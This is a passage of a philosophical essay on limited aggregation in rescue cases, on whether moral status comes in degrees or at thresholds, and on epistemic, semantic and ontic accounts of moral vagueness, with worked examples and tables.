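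Supporters of limited aggregation hold that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Somewhere between the two, there must then be a least severe harm that can still outweigh a death in large enough numbers. Suppose that harm is losing a hand, and the next one down is losing a finger. Then a little over a thousand lost hands outweigh a death, but a billion lost fingers do not. The jump is tiny for each person, since a lost finger would otherwise have had only a ten-thousandth of the weight of a death, but for a billion people it adds up to the weight of 100,000 deaths.

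A rescuer could break the chain by rejecting one of the ten-to-one steps and holding that no number of lost fingers outweighs a lost hand, or by accepting every step but denying that they combine. Voorhoeve's rule allows her to accept every step, because lost fingers can be relevant to a lost hand without being relevant to a death. Her choices are then not transitive. Tomlin doesn't find this alarming, and gives an example in which even a utilitarian's choices are not transitive. Someone has to give a benefit to A, B or C. Other people would be happiest if A got it and least happy if C did, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian should then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Denying that "better than" is transitive goes much further, though the philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to consider it.

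Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, uses a test from Voorhoeve to mark the break between harms that are relevant to a death and harms that aren't. The test is based on what people may do for themselves. A woman who can either save herself from paraplegia or save a stranger's life is plausibly allowed to save herself, so claims against paraplegia are relevant to a death. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so she can hardly complain if a rescuer with no special reason to favour her saves the stranger instead of preventing her headache.

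This gives a reason for having a line and for roughly where it falls, which is more than most defenders of a threshold for killing can offer. It doesn't give an exact point, because whether someone may let a stranger die to keep a hand, or a finger, is about as hard to answer as the original question. Frances Kamm instead explains relevance by appealing to the respect owed to the person with most to lose, and Victor Tadros thinks the conditions for relevance are morally basic, but neither idea fixes a point between the hand and the finger.

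### Is this only the heap again?

Looking for the break is like looking for the grain whose removal stops a heap from being a heap. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that every spectrum argument generates a sorites argument. In the rescue cases, a harm is "weighty" if some number of people facing it can outweigh one death. Paralysis is weighty, and if a harm is weighty, a very slightly lesser harm seems weighty too. Repeating this step enough times implies that a mild headache is weighty.

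Thomas also gives a spectrum argument that is really a sorites argument. In his sense, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Any pleasure, it seems, can be outdone by one that is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a barely noticeable pleasure, if long enough, outdoes hours of ecstasy. The step fails only where the pleasure stops being ecstatic, and "ecstatic" is vague.

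The same diagnosis could apply to harms. Suppose there are a hundred tiny steps from death to a headache, and a hundred equally acceptable places for the break. Each step then holds under 99 of the 100 placements, which helps explain why it seems true, but the conclusion about headaches is false under all of them. Thomas considers this a serious candidate but doesn't claim that it is the right account of every spectrum argument. Another reply is that some neighbouring options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Thomas points out that this would block the argument without explaining why the next option down had seemed better.

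In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer rejects the comparison with the heap. When people disagree about whether a borderline pile is a heap, they are describing the same pile in two ways, and little depends on which description they choose. Pummer thinks that "better" and "not better" instead correspond to two different ways things could be. He lists about a dozen authors who have defended some version of the comparison, including Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz, though not all of them accept the version he attacks.

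Pummer's other objection is to hypersensitivity, his term for a slight difference of one kind making a radical difference of another kind. Vagueness can make it indeterminate where the break falls, but there is still a break. Pummer compares this with the claim that, of a hundred possible worlds with exactly the same natural properties, ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all. That claim is no easier to believe if it is indeterminate which world is the exception.

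Defenders of a break could answer that the difference between everyone in a group losing a hand and everyone losing a finger isn't slight, because many small differences add up. Pummer's reply to this concerns populations with different qualities of life. Suppose that no number of people at a slightly lower quality of life would be better than a million people at a higher one. Suppose also that we lower the million to that level one at a time, and after each change add as many people at the lower level as we like. If every change could be made up for in this way, the final population would be better than the original million, which contradicts the first supposition. So for at least one of the changes, no number of additional good lives can make up for one person's slight loss.

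That reply assumes that "better than" is transitive. It therefore has less force against Voorhoeve's rule, which is about whom to save and does not require transitive choices. But the break between the hand and the finger remains when each is compared directly with a death. Thomas's point about vagueness explains why nobody can find the break, while Pummer's point about hypersensitivity is a reason to doubt that there should be one.

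### How an extra option or patient reverses the choice

Nontransitive choices cause trouble when there are more than two options. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) gives the example of a rescuer who can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. The injuries are relevant to the death, and the headaches are relevant to the injuries but not to the death. A hundred injuries outweigh a death, and a thousand headaches outweigh an injury. In pairwise comparisons, the injuries therefore beat the death, the headaches beat the injuries, and the death beats the headaches. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats.

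With all three options open, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest claim competing with it. The headaches are too minor compared with a death to count, so the rescuer should prevent the injuries. If the dying person dies before the rescuer sets out, the headaches become relevant again. She should then prevent the headaches instead of the injuries, even though she was never going to save the dying person. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that the best option in a set remains the best when other options are removed.

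Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the dying person makes a moral difference while she is alive. They think it would be disrespectful to let her die for the sake of headaches, but not for the sake of 100 serious injuries. Tomlin finds this convincing. Mann keeps the idea of relevance but objects to judging it against the whole set of options, and argues that satisfying a claim can only be a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative. If Voorhoeve's version is right, a rescuer needs a complete list of options, including ones she would never choose, before she can rely on any answer.

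Tomlin's own objections concern groups in which people face different harms. In his cases, ten severe impairments outweigh a death and ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, but mild impairments are irrelevant to a death. A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment, and correctly heads for the 100. Then the crew learns that a dying person is with the 100. If relevance depends on the strongest claim on either side, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one remaining death, so the crew has to turn around and save the ten, even though the only change is that the larger group now includes a dying person.

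The crew could instead compare each claim only with the claims on the other side. The boat then stays on course, but the rule fails in a different case. Suppose a death has a weight of 1, a severe impairment 0.101 and a mild impairment 0.011. Ten people with severe impairments outweigh one dying person by 1.01 to 1. Suppose one person with a mild impairment then joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other side. The one mild impairment counts, because it competes only with severe impairments, and it raises the dying person's side to 1.011. The billion don't count, because they compete with a death. The dying person's side now wins, even though the other side gained a billion times as many people with mild impairments. Tomlin doubts that any choice of comparison can avoid both problems.

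Joe Horton developed this criticism into what he called a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. Hart (2024) explains it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using hospital wards and four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims match one claim on the level above, four match one claim two levels above, and claims further below are irrelevant.

| Wards competing for resources | Comparison | Winner |
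|---|---|---|
| A (1 death) and B (5 lost limbs) | Four lost limbs match the death, leaving one over | B |
| C (100 paraplegias) and D (1,000 lost fingers) | 400 lost fingers match the paraplegias, leaving 600 over | D |
| A (1 death) and D (1,000 lost fingers) | Lost fingers are irrelevant to a death | A |
| C (100 paraplegias) and B (5 lost limbs) | Five lost limbs cannot match 100 paraplegias | C |

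Suppose the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and must choose between the two merged wards. The top two rows suggest choosing B and D, while the bottom two suggest choosing A and C. Whichever it chooses, it will reject a pair of wards that each won when compared separately.

The other half of the dilemma is that adding more patients to the chosen ward than to the other can make the hospital switch wards. A hospital can treat only one of two wards. The first has one dying patient, the second has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger, and the hospital chooses the first. Then 100 patients about to lose a limb arrive in the first ward and five arrive in the second. Under some versions of the relevance rule, the five lost limbs outweigh the death and the 1,000 lost fingers outweigh the 100 lost limbs, so the hospital switches to the second ward.

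Hart agrees that this would be devastating, but thinks it is avoidable. He would match each claim with the closest relevant claims on the other side. This matches the five lost limbs with five of the 100 and leaves nothing relevant to outweigh the death, so the method still favours the dying patient's ward. After the merger, the same method favours A and C, because it matches the lost limbs with paraplegias instead of the death. Hart accepts this reversal. He compares the wards to football teams, which can win even if each player is worse than their opposite number, because of how the players play together.

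Horton uses an example to argue that such reversals are absurd. A rescuer has buttons for saving A and B on her left and C and D on her right, and may press one on each side. If her arms are too short to press a button on each side at once, she seems to face two separate choices and should save B and D. If they were slightly longer, she would face one choice and could save A and C. Hart replies that the answer depends on whether choosing B prevents her from choosing C, not on the length of her arms. She should save A and C if it does, and B and D if it does not. This is a better test than arm length, but the choice between the same two sets of patients still depends on whether another combination was available.

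Medical budgets raise a further problem, because a hospital can usually treat some patients from each group. In one of Tomlin's cases, a hospital has $1 million. One patient will die without a treatment that costs $500,000, 40 face severe impairments that cost $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 face mild impairments that cost $100 each to treat. The hospital could start with the dying patient, who has the strongest claim, and ask what else that $500,000 could do. It could prevent 20 severe impairments, which together outweigh the death. The other $500,000 would then go to 5,000 patients with mild impairments, because the hospital can treat 250 of them for the price of one severe case.

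But ten severe impairments were already enough to outweigh the death. If the hospital treats only ten, it has another $250,000 to treat 2,500 more patients with mild impairments. The hospital would then be spending money that could have helped save a life on impairments too mild to count against a death. Tomlin is unsure which policy shows proper respect for the dying patient, so even a precise ranking of harms would not settle how to spend the budget.

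### Repairs

One way to avoid these reversals is to decide in advance which claims are serious, without comparing them with competing claims. Supporters of a fixed threshold count a claim as serious if the harm affects the basic capacities a person needs for a good life, such as thinking, moving about and forming relationships. Death, paralysis and lost limbs qualify, but liver spots and broken fingernails don't. Serious claims can all be added together and weighed against one another, and lesser claims never count against them. Since a claim's status doesn't depend on what else is at stake, removing an option or adding a dying person cannot change it.

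With a fixed threshold, one of the ten-to-one steps fails completely. If a broken finger is just above the line and a headache is below it, one broken finger outweighs any number of headaches, while a little over 100,000 broken fingers outweigh a death. If the line fell between two more similar harms, preventing a single one-inch cut could take priority over preventing any number of 0.9-inch cuts. Supporters answer that if the line does fall there, the longer cut interferes with the body's basic functions and the shorter one doesn't, so the two differ in kind. They add that the line may be fuzzy. But mobility and most other basic capacities also come in degrees, so the same question arises about how much of each is basic. A fixed threshold puts the sharp change in priority between different harms than Voorhoeve's rule does, and the change is harder to accept there, because under his rule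 many 0.9-inch cuts could still outweigh a one-inch cut.

Alec Walen would make relevance itself a matter of degree. As Mann describes his proposal, a claim gradually loses moral weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, until its weight reaches zero. For illustration, let d be the number of steps below death, and let each step divide the strength of a claim by ten. Under an on/off rule that excludes everything four or more steps down, the weight of a claim against a death is

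w(d) = 10^(−d) if d < 4, and w(d) = 0 if d ≥ 4.

A simple gradual version is

w(d) = 10^(−d) × (1 − d/4) if d < 4, and w(d) = 0 if d ≥ 4.

The table gives the approximate number of people needed to balance one death.

| Steps below death | Pure aggregation | On/off relevance | Gradual relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 3.9 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 318,000 |
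| 3.99 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 3.9 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | No number | No number |
| 6 | 1 million | No number | No number |

Suppose a million people face the same harm. Under the on/off rule, their claims together weigh as much as 102 deaths if the harm is 3.99 steps below death, and nothing if it is four steps below. Under the gradual rule, the total falls only from about a quarter of a death to nothing. By then, the choice under the gradual rule has already switched from the million to the dying person, between 3.96 and 3.97 steps, where the two sides weigh almost the same.

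The gradual rule removes the jump for a group of any given size, leaving only an ordinary point where the choice changes from one option to the other. But the total weight of the harms falls more steeply as the group grows. For a billion people, it falls from the equivalent of 256 deaths to zero over the last hundredth of a step, which is almost as abrupt as a jump. Someone also has to decide where the weight reaches zero. The gradual rule doesn't prevent the circle among the death, the injuries and the headaches either, since Mann says her arguments about such choices apply equally to Walen's model.

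Hybrid views keep the jump and add another condition on when it applies. Hart motivates his with three cases. If a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another's and cure a sore throat, he thinks she should toss a coin, because a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. If she can save either one life or another life and 100 people's hands, she should save the life and the hands. If she must choose between one life and 100 people's hands, she should save the life. A lost hand is therefore serious enough to break a tie between two deaths but not to outweigh one, while a sore throat is not serious enough to do either. This fits the three judgements, but it requires two thresholds, one for outweighing a death and a lower one for breaking a tie.

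Steuwer balances claims against each other one by one, starting with the strongest. His local condition allows a claim to balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. His global condition lets a person with a strong claim veto considering claims that are irrelevant to hers, if considering them would mean that nobody saves her. The lifeboat stays on course under this rule, because the dying person has no reason to veto the mild impairments that help her side. But the person competing with the life and the 100 hands could apparently veto considering the hands, so the rule does not fit all three of Hart's judgements. Hart also argues that it still allows a version of the reversal in which a group loses after gaining more. In both hybrids, the line between relevant and irrelevant claims is as sharp as before.

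Pure aggregation removes the jump. It also avoids the reversals, because every claim keeps its weight whatever else is at stake. Horton concludes that rescuers should always aggregate, and Alastair Norcross argues that letting enough headaches outweigh a life is less terrible than it looks. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off increases the number of headaches needed, but enough headaches will still outweigh a death as long as each has some fixed weight.

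A cap on the total weight of each kind of harm could prevent this. Suppose that headaches, however many there are, can together count for at most half a death, that cases of paralysis can count for at most five deaths, and that the cap rises smoothly for harms in between. Then headaches never outweigh a life, and there is no jump. But each additional person counts for less, as when absolutists let the value of saving lives level off. Steuwer objects that, once n is large enough, the cap makes it better to save n people from a severe disability and one from a headache than to save n + 1 people from the disability.

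Tomlin was prepared to accept the relevance view until he worked out cases like the lifeboat. He now thinks the choice is between pure aggregation and some new form of limited aggregation. He adds that accepting pure aggregation about whom to save does not settle what a rescuer may do to save them. Someone who would let one person die to cure enough headaches can still hold that killing someone for that purpose is wrong.

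## Does a being's claim to life come in degrees or all at once?

In the rescue cases so far, everyone in danger was a person, and each death weighed the same. Most people would save a child before a dog, and many would save one child before several dogs. The usual explanation is that the child has a higher moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog's pain is a reason to help because of the dog's own status, separate from any reason that its owner's distress gives us because of the owner's status.

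Many philosophers believe there is a highest level of moral status, which they call full moral status. Those who have it are very strongly protected against being killed, even to save several others, and they are all equal because no status ranks higher. Most people outside philosophy think that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status, as other adults do, and that most animals don't, but they disagree about foetuses and great apes. As the philosopher Jeff McMahan formulates the equality of those with full moral status, killing one person is as wrong as killing another whatever their age, intelligence or temperament, even though a young victim loses more than an old one. This view still allows age to count in decisions about whom to save, as it does in some medical systems.

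The capacities usually said to give a being its moral status, such as sentience (the capacity to feel), self-awareness and rationality, come in degrees. People have these capacities to different degrees, yet people are supposed to have exactly equal status.

To compare the proposed solutions, suppose that a single scale from 0 to 10 measures whatever capacity matters, and that moral status determines moral weight. A dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. These figures are hypothetical and come from Floris and Timmer (2025), *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. Real capacities may not fit on a single scale. Dougherty imagines someone who has some but not all of the abilities that make a person morally responsible, such as rationality, self-governance and acting on ethical reasons. That person could be a borderline case of moral responsibility without being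 at the midpoint of any scale.

### The developing embryo

The sorites argument about the embryo in the incubator and the cat used steps of one millisecond, of which there are about 118 billion between fertilisation and a child's third birthday. Dougherty writes that an observer with a powerful microscope would see cells gradually multiplying and differentiating. None of these changes looks like the one that raises a human being's status above a cat's. It would be strange if killing the embryo to spare the cat became wrong when a few particular strands of protein bound together.

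If moral status arrives all at once, a being goes from having none to having all of it within one of those 118 billion milliseconds. If moral weight grows evenly from nothing to that of a three-year-old, each millisecond adds less than a hundred-billionth of the total. At some moment the embryo's weight passes the cat's and the choice between them changes, but someone who misjudged that moment by a week would be wrong by only about half of one per cent of a three-year-old's moral weight. Graded status therefore deals well with the embryo, but it causes trouble later, because children go on developing after the age of three, and few people think that a child's life counts for a little more every week.

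### Everyone inside the circle

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) tries to explain how people can be equal when their capacities are not. He thinks we owe equal justice to moral persons, who can form a conception of their own good and have a sense of justice, at least to a certain minimum degree. He bases their equality on what he calls a range property, such as being inside a circle. Points inside the circle have different positions, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, Rawls regards an exceptional sense of justice as a natural talent that might make someone a good judge but gives them no extra basic rights.

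The child and the adult therefore count equally, although they score 6 and 10. Rawls would protect the child even if she scored 1, because he requires only a potential that people ordinarily realise in time. He applies this to infants and children, though taken literally it would also cover the single cell in the incubator. This literal reading avoids drawing a line during development, but it conflicts with the judgement that one may kill the cell rather than the cat.

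Rawls thinks we do not owe a dolphin strict justice, and his reason is reciprocity: "Those who can give justice are owed justice." He still thinks cruelty to it is wrong, and he leaves open how much its life counts.

Critics ask why only the edge of the circle should matter. *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (Andersson 2022) quotes the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that if we value a capacity, we must value a greater capacity even more. Rawls thought this kind of objection assumed a theory based on maximising something, such as satisfaction, under which differences in ability could justify different rights. His own theory isn't based on maximising anything.

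That removes one reason for unequal status without giving a reason for equality. Andersson supplies one by pointing out that Rawls was writing about fair terms of cooperation within a society. Anyone with the capacities needed to take part can be an equal member, and further differences in ability depend on morally arbitrary factors. This is a good reason to give people equal basic rights, but it is less relevant to deciding whom to rescue. A three-year-old contributes little more to social cooperation than a dolphin does, and people would save her first for reasons other than what she may contribute later.

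Christiano (2014) ends with a dilemma. Either differences in rational capacity make people unequal in one respect, though equal in another, or differences above a threshold are like differences in talent and do not affect status. Rawls's circle is a version of the second option, so it needs a threshold.

### Status by degrees

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan starts from the premises that the features that make a being matter come in degrees and that, unless something prevents it, beings with more of those features should count for more. In the simplest version, moral weight equals capacity, so the dolphin has a weight of 4, the child 6 and the adult 10. The child counts for slightly more than the dolphin because she has slightly more of what matters, and nobody has to justify a line between them. But the gap between the child and the adult is twice as large as that between the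 child and the dolphin.

Kagan accepts that, on his view, beings with capacities far beyond ours would have a higher status than we do, and human beings with very severe cognitive impairments may have a lower one. He would still give these humans a higher status than animals with similar capacities, because they could have been persons. He worries most about the implication that some ordinary adults would have a slightly lower status than others, since their capacities also differ.

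His solution is to use only a few levels of status. He argues that moral rules should suit people as they are, with limited knowledge and limited motivation, an approach he calls practical realism. With ten or twenty levels, people would often put a being on the wrong one, so he expects about half a dozen at most. One would be for persons, and the others might be for groups such as dolphins and great apes, dogs and pigs, rabbits and cows, fish and reptiles, and insects. People would normally go by species and make exceptions only in obvious cases, such as a golden retriever that took a "supervitamin" and began to write poetry. With so few levels, all ordinary adults would share one.

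This restores equality among adults, but it also brings back a line between the dolphin's level and the child's. Kagan's reason for the line is practical, and it supports having few levels without showing where each should begin. The equality also depends on human limitations. His case for a single level would be weaker if people could measure one another's capacities accurately and act on the results. Lloyd, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, challenges the starting point, which is that an equally severe harm is worse when it happens to a human being than to a dog or a cow. He thinks our intuitions support this less than one might suppose.

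Kagan calls the rival view "unitarianism". It holds that all people and animals who matter morally have the same status. Unitarians can still save the child before the dolphin if she would lose more by dying. But if both faced the same pain, neither would have priority. So a claim to life can come in degrees even if status doesn't, because some beings would lose more by dying than others.

David DeGrazia has explored both possibilities. His *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) presents two models of graded status. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, describes one as a sliding scale and the other as having two tiers, with full status for persons and a lower status for other sentient beings. But according to Douglas, in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, DeGrazia has also tentatively defended what he calls the Interests Model, on which all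 sentient beings have the same status.

### The arbitrariness objection

Threshold deontologists struggle to explain why one more life should make a killing permissible. Floris and Timmer raise a similar objection to thresholds of status. If a capacity of degree x is just enough for a certain status, the slightly lower degree x − 1 is not, and it is hard to see what could justify the difference. With a threshold at 5, the child has the higher status and the dolphin does not. At 4 both would have it, and at 7 neither would. McMahan thinks a threshold of this kind is "not so much a line as a chasm", so a great deal depends on where it is set.

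The most common reply is that the threshold is vague rather than sharp. Floris and Timmer answer, much as Ellis did about killing, that a vague threshold can still be arbitrary, because two almost identical beings can be on different sides of one of its edges. They add that vagueness matters more when the stakes are high. A parent can tell a child to play outside until dark, but Floris and Timmer do not think anything as important as moral status should rest on such a vague boundary.

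Another reply is to base status on a property that a being either has or lacks. Water can be more or less cold, for example, but it is either frozen or not. Floris and Timmer point out that laws of nature explain why water freezes at the temperature it does, just as the rules of an exam explain its pass mark. No law of nature explains how much reasoning makes a being a person, and if people simply agreed on an amount, they could use that agreement to justify their prejudices.

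Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness (having experiences at all) as a property that does not depend on passing a threshold. If he is right, there could be a special moment in the embryo's development after all. But the dolphin would then presumably have the same status as the child, and so would a mouse if mice are conscious.

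Kagan's premises suggest a third reply, that any amount of the capacity is enough for some status. Floris and Timmer doubt that anyone can specify exactly which mental abilities add up to the first trace of autonomy, so this reply would still leave the question of where to draw the line. They add that if more autonomy brings more status, adults are unequal again. If it doesn't, a creature that sets itself only three goals in its life, one a decade and each to have lunch, would be the equal of every human adult. They borrow this awkward case from the philosopher Richard Arneson.

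### A smaller step

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds, and that these thresholds are arbitrary. They propose to reduce how much depends on them. On their "moderate discontinuity view", beings just above and just below a threshold can differ only moderately in status, and any large difference must come mainly from how far the beings are from the threshold.

There can be a threshold without a sudden jump in moral status. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, discusses a principle on which status grows in proportion to a being's morally relevant properties until they reach a threshold. If status stays constant beyond that point, it rises gradually to its maximum and then stops rising.

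The table compares six rules. Where a rule has a threshold, it is set at 5. The sizes of the small steps are only examples. The last two columns assume that a rescuer adds up the weights and that everyone would lose the same amount by dying.

| Rule | Weight of dolphin, child, adult | Dolphins needed to outweigh one child | Dolphins needed to outweigh one adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0, 10, 10 | No number | No number |
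| Large step, level above it | 4, 10, 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight equals capacity | 4, 6, 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Small step, rising above it | 4, 7, 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Small step, level above it | 4, 6, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| No step, level above 5 | 4, 5, 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only the first two rules give the child and the adult equal weight and rank both far above the dolphin, and they need a large jump between 4 and 6. With a small step or none, either the adult counts for more than the child, or both count for only a little more than the dolphin. Floris and Timmer argue that this holds in general, so people cannot consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above all other animals. Floris and Timmer keep equality, so on their view a person's interests have only weak priority over those of dolphins and great apes, and minor human benefits such as entertainment cannot justify harming these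 animals.

Their argument depends on the principle that a line nobody can justify should make only a moderate difference. Someone who is more certain of human equality and human superiority than of that principle could accept a large jump at an unexplained point, as McMahan's chasm seems to require. Treating everyone above the line equally also needs a justification, because their capacities still vary. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, offers one based on a moral attitude we owe to human beings as holders of moral status.

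The child's score of 6 measures only what she can do now. If potential also counts, as Rawls thought, she belongs with the adult at 10. Her distance from the dolphin could then explain a large difference in status without a large step. This reasoning does not cover people whose severe cognitive impairments are permanent. Rawls wrote that they "may present a difficulty" and did not pursue it. Kagan thinks workable rules might put most of them on the same level as everyone else, because people are bad at identifying those who fall just short of being persons. He thinks the most extreme cases might still rank lower.

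## Is there an exact line that nobody can find?

Thresholds for killing, for relevant harms and for moral status are all hard to place. They may have exact positions that nobody can find, or they may have no exact positions at all. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) introduces the problem with a choice between saving your friend and saving a group of strangers. It seems permissible to save your friend over a few strangers but not over very many, and no number seems to mark the limit. Dougherty treats thirteen strangers as a borderline case.

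Suppose you clearly may save your friend rather than six or fewer strangers, you clearly may not if there are 21 or more, and every number from seven to 20 is borderline. Let L be the largest number of strangers you may leave to die in order to save your friend. L could then be any of the 15 whole numbers from six to 20.

### A limit that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that L has an exact value that nobody can know. If L is 11, you may save your friend rather than 11 strangers but not rather than 12, and however long you thought about it, you could not learn that the verdict changes there. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke seems to have held a view like this in the early 18th century. In a passage that Dougherty quotes, Clarke compares right and wrong to two colours that run into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find where one ends, although right and wrong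 differ as much as black and white.

Timothy Williamson, the best-known modern epistemicist, argues that nobody can know such a limit. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, sets out the argument using his example of baldness. On his view, the way people use the word "bald" gives it an exact boundary. Suppose being bald means having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp, and someone happens to say so. She is right, but slightly different usage would have moved the boundary to 3,831 hairs, and she would have said the same thing and been wrong. Knowledge requires a belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Her belief is not safe, so it is a lucky guess rather than knowledge.

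The same reasoning applies to "permissible". If L is 11 and you say that it is 11, you are right. But if people had used the word slightly more generously towards friends, the limit would have been 12, and you might still have said 11. You can still know the clear cases. For example, you can know that you may save your friend rather than three strangers, because no small shift in usage would have made that sentence false.

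Many people find it incredible that our messy habits of speech could give a word such an exact boundary. Epistemicism also implies that people have duties they cannot know about. Dougherty gives the example of someone who has promised to be at a restaurant at 7 pm and can arrive on time only by taking a taxi. There would be an exact fare, perhaps $35.41, above which she no longer has to pay for the taxi. Some philosophers think that a moral fact must be able to guide action, and nobody could act on a cutoff they cannot know.

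Epistemicists who are also moral realists can explain how L could be exact without relying on habits of speech. Dougherty compares moral words with "orangutan", which arguably refers to a real biological group even if people sometimes apply the word to the wrong apes. If the world contains a real moral category of permissible acts, "permissible" could refer to that category despite small differences in how people speak. L could then be exact because the category is exact. But a small shift in usage wouldn't move L, so Williamson's argument would no longer explain why nobody can know it. Dougherty suggests that nobody can know it because our powers of investigation are too limited.

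### Words that nobody made exact

Under semantic views, nobody has ever decided exactly what "permissible" means. Our use of the word rules out a limit of 2 or 500, but it doesn't determine which of the 15 candidates from 6 to 20 is the limit. Each candidate is an acceptable way of making the word exact. In the most common version, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words exact, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So it is true that you may save your friend rather than six strangers, and false that you may save them rather than 21. With 13 strangers, saving your friend is permissible on eight of the 15 candidates and impermissible on the other seven, so the claim that you may do it is neither true nor false.

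Strangely, it follows that "there is an exact limit" is true, because every candidate supplies one. Yet "the limit is 11" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for every other number from 6 to 20. Supervaluationists accept this because it lets them keep ordinary logic. For example, they can still say that saving your friend rather than 13 strangers is either permissible or not.

Under degree views, a sentence can be partly true. Suppose that the truth of "you may save your friend rather than N strangers" falls evenly from 1 at six strangers to 0 at 21. For values of N in this range, its degree of truth is

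t(N) = (21 − N) / 15.

Degrees of truth explain why the sorites argument is so persuasive. Moving from one number of strangers to the next never lowers the degree of truth by more than 1/15, so in a standard version of the theory every step is at least 14/15 true. But fifteen such losses are enough to take the argument from a true premise to a false conclusion. The table compares the three views, using 11 as an example of the epistemicist's unknown limit.

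| Strangers | Epistemicism, if L is 11 | Supervaluationism | Degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Permissible | True that it is permissible | 1 |
| 7 | Permissible | Neither true nor false | 0.93 |
| 13 | Wrong | Neither true nor false | 0.53 |
| 20 | Wrong | Neither true nor false | 0.07 |
| 21 | Wrong | False that it is permissible | 0 |

With 13 strangers, 0.53 is the degree to which "saving your friend is permissible" is true. It isn't how confident you should be, since on this view there is no further fact to be confident about, and it isn't a measure of your friend's moral weight. Degree views also have an awkward result about contradictions. In the standard version, an "and" statement is as true as its less true half, so "saving your friend is permissible and it is not" is 0.47 true, although it sounds plainly false.

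Dougherty has a more general doubt about tracing moral vagueness to language. If you learn that the conventions for "red" don't settle whether a reddish-orange patch is red, you stop worrying, because you already know what the patch looks like. But you still have to decide whether to let 13 strangers die after learning that the conventions for "permissible" don't settle whether you may. Learning that letting them die is permissible to degree 0.53 wouldn't help either. These views may describe the word correctly but leave out why the question mattered.

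### Moral facts that are themselves unsettled

Under ontic views, the vagueness is in morality itself. It is unsettled whether you may save your friend rather than 13 strangers, and it would remain unsettled even for someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Robust moral realists believe that moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world and don't depend on what anyone thinks. Schoenfield argues that if these realists accept moral vagueness at all, they must accept an ontic view of it, because she rules out the semantic and epistemic alternatives.

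Schoenfield divides semantic views into "shifty" ones, on which small changes in how a community uses the word "permissible" change what the word refers to, and "rigid" ones, on which they don't. Against shifty views, she imagines a couple agonising over whether it would be permissible to abort a fetus at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses "permissible", and they conclude with relief that the abortion is permissible on every meaning consistent with that usage. Schoenfield thinks that a survey like this could settle whether a man is bald, but that it is no way to resolve a moral dilemma. It would be just as odd to use one to decide whether to let 13 strangers die.

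A rigid view avoids the anthropologist problem, but its defenders have to explain why the meaning of "permissible" stays fixed when the meanings of words like "bald" do not. Suppose the limits from 6 to 20 are all equally good candidates and no change in usage could narrow the range. Even if everyone agreed on 11, the meaning of the word would still be unsettled among all 15. No improvement in our language would then remove the vagueness, so Schoenfield concludes that the vagueness must come from the moral facts.

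Williamson's argument requires the limit to move with usage. That is a shifty view, so Schoenfield rejects the argument for the same reason. Another epistemicist, Roy Sorensen, has suggested that nobody can know truths about borderline cases because nothing in the world makes them true. Schoenfield replies that this explanation works only for truths that could have been otherwise, and basic moral truths plausibly could not have been. A realist could say that people are simply ignorant of L, but then L isn't vague, just as the number of stars isn't vague merely because nobody knows it.

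Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have thought ontic vagueness incoherent. Schoenfield doesn't defend it, and she accepts that someone who agrees with them could use her argument as a reason to give up robust realism or to deny that morality is vague. Constantinescu thinks vagueness is a problem for non-naturalists, who believe in moral properties that can't be reduced to natural ones. He argues that if these properties are vague, they must depend on our minds or be reducible after all. If they are exact but unknowable, it is hard to see how they could give anyone a reason to act.

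Sud replies in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* that a realist can explain the stability of "permissible" without appealing to unsettled moral facts. He uses conceptual role semantics, a theory on which a moral word gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, so small changes in usage don't affect that meaning. Schoenfield had considered a theory of this kind and argued that if several properties fit the role equally well, it is unsettled what the correct rules of practical reasoning support, which is a fact about morality and not about words. Both accept that better statistics on usage would not remove the vagueness, but they disagree about where it comes from.

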